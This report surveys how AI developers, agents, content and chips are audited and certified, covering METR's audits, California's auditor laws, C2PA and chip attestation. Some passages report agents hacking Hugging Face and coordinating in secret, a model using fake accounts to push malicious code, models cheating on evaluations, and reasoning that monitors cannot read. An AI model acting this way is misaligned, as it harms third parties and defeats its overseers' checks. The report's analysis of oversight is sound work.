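METR's broadest exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write out as they work, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not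 make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR also wrote a public report on all four companies. They saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to veto it, an improvement on earlier agreements.

METR lists the weaknesses of this arrangement. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the facts about itself for publication. It could also redact or anonymise those facts, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with them.

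CAs' auditors depend on their clients too, but outsiders can compare CAs in Mozilla's public tracker. AI developers have no equivalent.

### Audits after an accident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its models were responsible, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood information for an outside investigation.

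METR published damaging findings from the investigation in August. But Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had dictated the investigation's terms. Citing the *New York Times*, he wrote that OpenAI had allowed access to data on only one week of the operation. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks.

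Blumenthal is sponsoring a bill for compulsory audits, so the letter gives only one side. But if its account of the terms is right, the auditors could not have used those records to determine when the behaviour began or how far it had spread.

The investigation also used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR relies mainly on donations and does not charge the developers it examines, but free credits on this scale are another form of dependence. A model that analyses the logs of a closely related model may also miss the same problems that model would.

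METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It got broader terms from Anthropic after a misconfigured test connected Claude to the open internet, even though the instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent.

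### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. Training methods and release plans are valuable to competitors, and each outside tester adds a place from which an unreleased model could be stolen. A badly run test can also cause harm. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after cyber incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company announced new rules for outside testers when it lifted the pause at the end of August.

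Auditors largely accept these reasons but don't want developers alone to decide what those reasons cover. METR's public report comes with a statement on whether redactions affected its conclusions, and METR wants clearer standards for what developers must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that confidentiality is a reason to have audits, because companies cannot safely publish everything and somebody has to examine the secret material on the public's behalf. METR's pilot suggests this is practical, since four rivals let the same auditor read their models' raw reasoning.

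That kind of access may become less useful, because even an auditor with every log will learn little if much of the model's reasoning never appears in them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable". Blumenthal's letter cites safety researchers, including some whom OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, who warned that technical changes could make similar investigations harder.

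### From regulatory markets to California's law

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in a 2023 paper. A government would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The private regulators would choose their own methods and compete for clients, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome. Private regulators could probably hire experts and change their methods faster than a public agency.

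The proposal works best when officials can measure the outcome, as they can with car accidents. A lenient regulator of advanced AI might keep its licence for years because officials cannot count catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and developers would have good reason to choose that regulator.

California has adopted a much weaker version of this idea. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), sponsored a bill called SB 813. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the state's Attorney General designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Analysts for the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield" and noted that Fathom hoped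 to become a certifier itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill, though they seldom agree about lawsuits.

Legislators later considered a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards. The IVOs would have been what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "super-auditors" for the advanced standards. Legislators also dropped the commission, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026.

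The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. Applicants must show that they are competent and must disclose the tests and methods they propose to use. In writing its suspension rules, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, misleading statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

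Developers do not have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, so it no longer creates a presumption in the developer's favour. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any changes to its funding, and may redact trade secrets. The law does not require it to publish the results of its audits.

A companion law covers a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the agency must open by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell a "covered" audit in California without registering. SB 813 uses "covered" for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so technical evaluations like METR's may not count. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove the auditor and refer the case to the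 Attorney General. Auditors may not seek a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier version of the law would have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer federal requirements for independent assessment.

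### AVERI and levels of assurance

A developer can say that outsiders have audited its model whether they spent two weeks on its documents or a year inside the company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to make that difference clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not audit themselves.

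Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Audits at the lowest level examine particular systems for a limited time. Auditors at the highest level continuously verify a developer's claims, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them. Such a scale might avoid the problem with QWACs, which can look the same whether the vetting was strong or weak.

AVERI also wants auditors to examine the organisations that build AI instead of individual models. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this change. The Entrust case supports this approach because the company's long record mattered more than any single fault.

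Brundage calls AVERI a think tank in *The Launch of AVERI*, and it has no power to admit auditors or compel developers to accept them. Pressure on developers may come instead from business customers and insurers that demand audits, according to The Decoder, which also reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and these organizations could gain work if audits became universal. The paper states, however, that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

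### Certificates for management systems

The most established scheme certifies how a company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and process for correcting mistakes. The company hires a certifier, which first reads its documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns each year for a smaller audit.

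National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including what a certifier's auditors need to know about the technology. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an American audit firm.

Such a certificate gives little information about any particular model. A company could follow good procedures and still misjudge a dangerous system, since the certifier doesn't repeat the company's tests. PIP's notified body had the same limitation. The certificate is more useful to a bank or hospital that wants to know whether a supplier manages AI in an orderly way.

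### An insurer with its own standard

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up announced in July 2025, combines audits with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents that businesses use for work such as customer service. Auditors approved by AIUC check an agent's safeguards, and testers try to make it leak data, invent facts or take harmful actions. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter, and can help the business get insurance against the agent's mistakes.

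An insurer pays when an audit misses a serious fault, so it has a financial reason to prefer strict auditors. But AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and earns money from the insurance, so a customer refused a certificate may wonder which role was the reason. The policy limit also weakens the insurer's incentive. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a catastrophe, so it has much less reason than the public to prevent the catastrophe.

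### Who can turn an auditor away

Mozilla could turn away WoSign's auditor because CAs needed Mozilla's approval. The AI schemes give this power to different people, or to nobody:

| Scheme | Who admits the auditor | Who can reject its reports | Where failures appear | What happens to those it approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreements with developers | The developer | No official body | In the auditor's report or the system card, often after redaction | They hold no certificate to lose |
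| Regulatory markets (proposal) | The government, by licence | The government | Depends on each government's rules | They must buy oversight from another licensed regulator |
| California's IVOs (from 2028) | The Government Operations Agency | The agency can suspend the IVO; a court can give its audit little weight | No duty to publish audit results | The law does not say |
| AVERI's levels (proposal) | Nobody yet | Customers and insurers, if they adopt the levels | No register yet | No certificates yet |
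| ISO/IEC 42001 | A national accreditation body | The accreditation body can suspend the certifier; customers can refuse the certificate | Audit reports normally stay private | They usually have up to six months to move to another certifier |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC; an insurer can refuse cover | Mainly between the business, its auditor and AIUC | AIUC decides |

Only the ISO scheme has a settled procedure for the clients of a failed certifier. California could write one into its rules before 2028. Without one, a developer whose independent verification organization lost its status for dishonesty might keep citing the old audit, and a customer or court would have to decide how much to trust it.

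The developer pays the auditor in most of these schemes, and there is good evidence from outside AI that this matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

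The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the payment alone mattered. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model would deceive its developer. Still, California's ban on fees that depend on results leaves out most of what changed in Gujarat. The developer can still choose the IVO, which has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. METR avoids this problem by not charging, but it needs developers to invite it back, and it admits that this affected what it wrote.

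### The Paris Call

Governments and developers signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security, at a meeting hosted by France on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. The United States took part but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

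The signatories commit to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers make a weaker pledge to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators" where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Under those arrangements, the developer usually chooses the evaluator and sets the terms.

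The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This could have a greater effect than the pledge on outside testing, because it would let outsiders compare companies, which METR avoided doing in its pilot.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration also leaves open who decides whether an evaluator is qualified, who pays, and what a developer must do if the evaluator finds its model unsafe. A developer that judged outside testing inappropriate for its next model could skip it without breaking the pledge.

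## Trust lists and verification keys for AI content, agents and chips

People have to read and judge the report from an audit of an AI developer, but software can answer some narrower questions about AI by checking a signature, as a browser does. It can check whether a picture came from an AI image generator, which company runs an agent that visits a website, and whether a chip in a distant data centre is genuine. Each check depends on a trust anchor that somebody has to choose, and whoever chooses it may learn something about the people who rely on it.

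### How a picture gets its credentials

The leading system for content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its Content Credentials are signed records that accompany a picture, video or sound file.

Suppose a newspaper receives a picture that someone made with an AI image generator:

1. The generator wrote a record, called a manifest, which names the tool and states that AI made the picture. The manifest includes a digital fingerprint of the picture.
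2. The generator signed the manifest with its private key and attached its certificate.
3. It may also have sent a fingerprint of the data to a time-stamping authority, which returned a signed statement of the time.
4. The newspaper's software calculates the picture's fingerprint again, compares the two, checks the signature, and follows the certificate up to a CA on C2PA's trust list.

C2PA explains that any change to a picture after signing breaks the match between the picture and its signed record, called a manifest. A valid signature shows which product signed the manifest, but the manifest may still be false. A picture without a manifest could have come from any source, because a screenshot does not copy the manifest.

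In 2025 a photographer got Nikon's Z6III camera to sign an image that a different camera had taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues point out that C2PA's specification makes revocation checks optional. They found that C2PA-approved validators did not report Nikon's revocation, so an editor using one could have mistaken a fake picture for a genuine one.

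### Who gets onto C2PA's list

C2PA keeps the list of trust anchors itself. Version 2.0 of its specification introduced an official list in January 2024, but C2PA (2025) describes the list as unofficial and internal until the group set up a conformance programme. According to Trust over IP's briefing *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), that programme was due to launch on 4 June 2025 and to rely at first on companies' own assertions.

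A CA must meet C2PA's certificate policy to join the list. A camera, editing program or image generator must separately pass a conformance and security evaluation before a listed CA may issue it a certificate. Browser makers approve CAs but do not examine the websites that buy certificates from them. C2PA approves both the CAs and their customers, so it has more direct control over whose signatures are trusted.

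Each certificate also records an assurance level. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the highest level a product can reach depends on the security of its design, and a particular copy may get a lower one. A validator could use the level to tell a well-protected camera from a less secure program.

C2PA's obvious sanction against a bad product or CA is to remove it from the lists. It has already retired the interim list that early adopters relied on, freezing it on 1 January 2026. Content signed while a certificate on that list was valid stays valid under the old rules, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide *Trust lists*. C2PA's public Verify tool still used the frozen list when the guide appeared, so a newly approved signer could show up as unknown.

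Time-stamps make this kind of transition possible, as receipts from CT logs did when Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates. A validator can confirm that a product signed a picture while its certificate was valid, without asking the CA each time. But if a flaw like Nikon's goes unnoticed for a month, fakes signed and time-stamped during that month will still look valid after the revocation.

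C2PA's list covers products, but a reader may care more about who published the content. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, therefore keeps its own list of verified news publishers. Its *Verified News Publisher Certificate Policy* requires a certificate that names the publisher and is used to sign only on its behalf. A software supplier's shared certificate does not qualify, because listing it would make all the supplier's customers verified publishers. The press can thus vouch for its own members without controlling C2PA's list, much as a 2-QWAC identifies a website's owner without securing the connection.

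### Whose list the EU code relies on

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output so that machines can identify it as AI-generated. Systems already on sale had until 2 December, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). A voluntary code, written by independent experts with the AI Office's help, shows providers how to comply.

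*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for two layers of marking on most content. One is signed, time-stamped metadata of the kind C2PA defines. The other is an imperceptible watermark within the content, which should survive when someone strips the metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata and needs only a watermark, and passages shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) need no mark.

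The code calls for "relevant established standards or best practices" and requires signatories to protect their signing keys, but it does not specify which CAs may certify those keys. It relies on neither C2PA's list nor the eIDAS trusted lists. IPTC (2026) argues that only C2PA meets the code's description of signed metadata. IPTC has a stake in that reading because it builds its publisher list on C2PA, but no rival to C2PA has comparable reach.

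A provider could instead sign its output with a qualified electronic seal, the company equivalent of a qualified signature. European courts must presume that sealed data is intact and comes from the stated source. Validators that follow C2PA's rules would still treat the signer as unknown unless its CA was also on C2PA's list. The EU's and C2PA's lists could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same file, as Spain's and the browsers' lists did about Camerfirma.

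In practice the industry's list is far ahead. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories to the part on marking. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as adequate. Companies that choose another method have to convince national authorities one by one, so they have a reason to follow the common practice.

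States could still take a larger role. The code mentions a possible EU repository of recognised standards and technologies that the AI Office and the AI Board have assessed. If the Commission created one and accepted only certain trust lists, it would be choosing trust anchors for AI content. For now, the repository is only an example in an optional measure.

Watermarks need no trust list, but usually only the company that embedded a watermark can supply the means to detect it. The code therefore requires signatories to offer a detector, normally free of charge. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that points to the right detector. Submitting a picture to an online detector reveals the user's interest in it, so signatories must delete the picture immediately after the check. They may keep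 limited traffic logs for security.

### What signing reveals about creators

A photographer who documents abuses by a government may want to prove that a picture is genuine while staying anonymous. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains why that is hard. C2PA signatures use the same type of certificate as websites. The CA can always recognise a certificate it issued, and anyone can link two pictures that carry the same one, even if it contains no name.

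Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each picture, which prevents the public from linking the pictures to one another. The issuer can still trace each certificate. It might promise to keep no records, but a court order or a new policy could make it start keeping them.

Newer cryptography could also remove the issuer's power. In one method, a news agency would certify its photographers, and each could prove membership without anyone, including the agency, learning which member signed. Another lets a photographer replace the certificate in a finished file with a proof that the certificate was valid and came from a trusted CA. Paquin has built prototypes of both. The first needs changes to C2PA's specification, and existing validators cannot read the files the second produces.

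In a July 2026 report, WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, used seven scenarios to illustrate how credentials could lead to identity disclosure, profiling and surveillance. In one, recounted in Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, a documentary maker who criticises a government is traced through the credentials in the film. In another, someone loses a job opportunity for having verified content that the government disliked. The scenarios don't establish how often such harms occur.

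A government could identify signers without its own CA by ordering a CA or phone maker in its territory to say who received a certificate. It could also make credentials compulsory. An early WITNESS presentation, *Harms modelling in the C2PA*, considered a country that used the system to enforce laws on journalists' identity. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* adds that commercial and government identity systems can connect to C2PA, and that missing credentials can count against a picture. That last effect is the hardest to avoid, because people will learn to distrust unsigned pictures if signing works well, and may not believe a witness who leaves out the credentials for safety.

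### How a website can recognise an agent

Some AI agents click through websites as a person would. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives OpenAI's Operator as an example and describes such an agent's actions as nearly impossible to distinguish from its user's. A website can't rely on the name an agent gives for itself, because any program can copy that name.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces the agent's name with a signature. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key under its own domain. The agent signs each request it sends, and the website fetches the key and checks the signature. The company's domain name serves as its identity, and the website relies on an ordinary certificate when it fetches the key, so the system still depends on browser-style root stores.

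The protocol lets each website decide which companies deserve access, but many leave the decision to Cloudflare, the network company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Cloudflare runs a programme for verified bots and another for agents that sign their requests, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). Its position is like a browser maker's, because an operator it rejects may be shut out of much of the web.

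In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get round websites' bans, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misattributed some of the traffic, and that an agent fetching a page at a user's request is not a crawler. Cloudflare investigated the case, decided it and imposed the penalty, and it also sells services that control bots. Google faces a very similar complaint because it both makes a browser and runs a certificate authority.

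*Proof-of-Agentness* points out that a signed request does not prove that an AI model is taking part, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity. The signature identifies the operator rather than the user, which is good for privacy as long as operators do not give each customer a separate key. Cloudflare already sees the traffic of its clients' sites, but signatures let it follow one operator's agents across all of them with certainty. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns of a two-tier web in which sites admit known agents and block anonymous ones.

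### Which company stands behind the agent

A domain name may be enough for a news site that wants to limit crawlers. A bank or a wholesaler that signs contracts with an agent will want to know which legal entity it can sue. Several systems could tell it:

| System | What the website learns | Who vouches for it | Who can cut the operator off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The domain whose key signed the request | The domain's owner | Each website, or a company such as Cloudflare |
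| Agent cards in Google's A2A protocol | What the operator states about itself and its agent | Nobody else | Each company that deals with the agent |
| QWAC | The legal name and any registration number | A QTSP | The QTSP, or its home supervisor by withdrawing qualified status |
| European Business Wallet (proposed) | The company's legal identity and powers it has granted | The wallet provider and the issuers of the documents in the wallet | Supervisors can act against the provider |
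| Registry of AI-run companies (proposal) | The company and the keys of those who manage it | The state or an authority it designates | The registry |

Agent cards are the weakest, because any operator can publish whatever card it likes, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes. They are still useful between companies that already know each other.

The EU's candidate is the wallet described in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2025), which builds on eIDAS and justifies the wallet mainly by the paperwork it would save. The wallet's most useful feature for agents would be managing mandates digitally, so that a website could check whether a company had authorised an agent to act for it. Public bodies would have to accept the wallets for certain purposes, but companies would not have to use them. Providers would face a lighter test than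 QTSPs do, since they would only notify a supervisor, which would check on them afterwards.

An AI company could also identify its servers with a QWAC, as payment firms do when connecting to banks, or attach one to the domain where it publishes its Web Bot Auth key. A website would then learn which domain an agent came from and which company owns that domain.

*Who killed the EV cert?* (Lindsay, 2026) predicts that AI agents and the browsers' duty to support QWACs from January 2027 may bring back verified identity on the web. Lindsay founded QWAC.com, which sells the certificates, and so has a commercial interest in the prediction. The argument does avoid the main objection to EV certificates, because a program, unlike a person, can check a company's registration number on every visit. But Article 45 binds browser makers, so a developer whose agent works outside a browser can ignore QWACs.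 Fraudsters can also operate without one. The forecast therefore depends on agents refusing to deal with sites that lack a QWAC, which would shut out most of the web today.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry for companies that AI agents run. An agent would present a signed credential, and the other party would check it against the public keys in the registry. The paper models this system on web certificates and estimates that each check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. But a browser checks a certificate against a list it already has, while a registry that answers a query for every deal could record who trades with whom. The registry could avoid this by publishing its keys in bulk.

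### How a chip proves what it is

Remote attestation answers a different question. Suppose a hospital wants to run patients' records through an AI model on rented chips, and wants proof that the cloud company cannot read them. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips can isolate the work from the machine's owner and attest that they have done so:

1. The hospital's software sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
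2. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, and signs the measurements and the number with a key that comes from a secret Nvidia built into it.
3. The software follows the chip's certificate up to Nvidia's root and checks that Nvidia has not revoked it.
4. The software compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia has published for approved firmware.

The processor beside the chip needs a similar check, which relies on a root key held by Intel or AMD. Each maker certifies only its own chips and decides which firmware is acceptable. It can also revoke a chip's certificate, and the owner has no independent body to appeal to. A chip with a revoked certificate still runs, but customers who insist on attestation will stop using it.

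A company that checks attestations learns which chip made each request, when, and from which network address. Nvidia offers such a service, though customers can do most of the check on their own computers. Intel once used a scheme that let a chip sign as a member of a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it was, much like the anonymous signatures Paquin proposes for photographers. Intel retired its service for that scheme in 2025, and its current scheme identifies the machine.

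Attestation could make it harder for a company to do what PIP did and sell something other than what its assessor approved. A chip could sign a fingerprint of the AI model it is running, and a customer could compare it with the fingerprint of the model that an auditor tested. A match would prove that the two models are the same, but not that the auditor did a good job.

The keys are also only as safe as the hardware around them. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. Someone with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a secure one, and the researchers used this to defeat Nvidia's protection too. As with root stores, a single compromise is enough, because an attacker can use a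 key from any one genuine machine this way until the maker learns of the theft and revokes it. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which its owner always has.

### Checking where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rules by routing chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require makers to give export-controlled chips a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be or had been tampered with. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

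Attestation makes it possible to check a chip's location without a satellite receiver. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have been congested.

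The proof works only if the key stays inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. Extracting a key would be much harder than moving a crate of chips, so location checks would probably still catch most smuggling, especially on a large scale.

Today, attestation lets a customer verify a chip before using it. Under the bill, it would also be used to check the chip's location for a government that the owner may regard as hostile. Location reveals less than the data on a chip, but regular checks would show the US government where the world's AI computing power is and when it moves. Officials would then have reason to ask for a way to disable chips found where they are not allowed.

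Nvidia has preferred a voluntary version. In December 2025 it described optional software that customers can install to monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that the technology could estimate a chip's location from communication delays.

### Where a conflict like Article 45 has begun

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The US government had agreed only weeks earlier to let sales to China resume. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts had reportedly described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

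Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers and hostile states. China published no technical evidence of either. Its officials may also have had a commercial motive, since they later discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped Chinese chip makers. But the worry had some basis, as Reuters reported in August that American officials had secretly hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, though not in the chips themselves.

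Among AI content, agents and chips, only chips have so far led governments to fight over a private company's root. As with Article 45, the dispute arises because a state depends on keys that a foreign company holds, and does not trust that company, or the company's government, to use them only for their stated purpose. The EU wanted browser makers to recognise certificates from providers that its states had approved, whereas American lawmakers want Nvidia to use its own keys to help enforce export law. Nobody has yet required Nvidia to accept anyone else's keys. China's response so far resembles Russia's state CA, since buying chips from Huawei or another Chinese company moves the keys to a company under Chinese law.

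No such conflict has started over AI content. The EU could have imposed its trusted lists in the 2026 code but left the choice of list open, and the largest AI developers signed the code. The clearest dispute over agents so far is between two American companies, Cloudflare and Perplexity. The public registries and wallets that might bring governments into it are still proposals.

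## Which tasks states, industry and independent bodies can each do for AI

Certifying AI involves several powers, which different organisations can hold, whereas the dispute over Nvidia's chips is only about control of the keys. On the web, separate organisations write the common rules, inspect the CAs and decide which ones to accept. Under eIDAS, supervisors and courts divide the work.

Checking an AI model also involves several tasks. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor needs access to the model itself, a monitor needs to see its current activity, and an investigator needs saved logs of its past activity.

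States, industry consortia and independent technical bodies such as METR could each do some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) falls between these categories because the government runs it, but it tests models without licensing them.

| Task | States | Industry consortia | Independent technical bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Fair: laws bind everyone, but the standards behind the EU's AI Act are more than a year late | Fair: members know the technology, but may write rules that suit them or shut out rivals | Fair: they can design good tests, but nobody has to use them |
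| Admitting certifiers | Good: an authority does not need a certifier's approval to sell anything | Poor: developers would choose their own judges | Fair: they can judge competence, but in a small field they would be judging colleagues |
| Auditing | Fair: officials can demand access, but few governments have the staff | Poor: rivals would see one another's secrets | Good: they have expertise and no model to sell, if someone else guarantees money and access |
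| Monitoring | Fair: they can compel reports, but developers write them | Fair: developers and cloud companies hold the logs, but have reasons to keep bad news private | Fair: they have reason to publish what they find, but see only what others give them |
| Removal | Good: only a state can stop a developer that refuses, though it may act slowly or for bad reasons | Fair: a cloud company or app store can act within hours, but only on its own service | Poor: they can only withdraw a certificate and publish a warning |
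| Appeal | Good: courts are independent of both sides | Poor: companies would review their own decisions | Fair: they can repeat a disputed test, but cannot overturn a ban |
| Liability | Good: the law can make a certifier compensate strangers | Fair: insurers pay, up to the policy limit | Poor: a small non-profit could not pay for a large accident |

### What a test can prove

A CA can automatically check whether an applicant controls a domain. It gives the applicant a random value to put on the website or in the domain's DNS records, and its software then looks for the value there. The check either passes or fails, and another CA could repeat it.

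Nobody has a test like that for the safety of an AI model. Testers give the model tasks, watch what it does, and then guess how it will behave elsewhere. The guess depends on the model acting the same way in a test as in ordinary use, and recent models often suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

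A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, but Anthropic's own figures suggest that the suspicion sometimes affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews these figures. In 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, tools that read the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and a certifier would need to know both.

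Good test results are hard to interpret. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organisations have expert staff and had access to the models. A commercial certifier with a checklist and a few weeks would be much less able to determine the cause.

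Models can also corrupt a test without recognising that it is a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so a model may seem to have a skill when it has only found a way round the task. Developers now also use models to build the tests. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug their own evaluation systems, which a misaligned model could sabotage.

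A certificate for an AI model can still state useful facts, such as which version the certifier tested, what access it had, and what the results were. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have similar obligations. Apollo Research (2026) notes that they must try to prevent models from deceiving evaluators and must leave a safety margin for what the tests cannot settle. A certifier could report on the size of that margin, but it could not honestly declare the model safe the way a CA declares who controls a domain.

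When certificate authorities made poor checks, the web responded by monitoring the certificates they issued, through Certificate Transparency (CT) logs. Monitoring is promising for AI too, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One monitoring method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out, but GPT-6 Astra can now solve, without writing out any reasoning, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous record was about 6 minutes.

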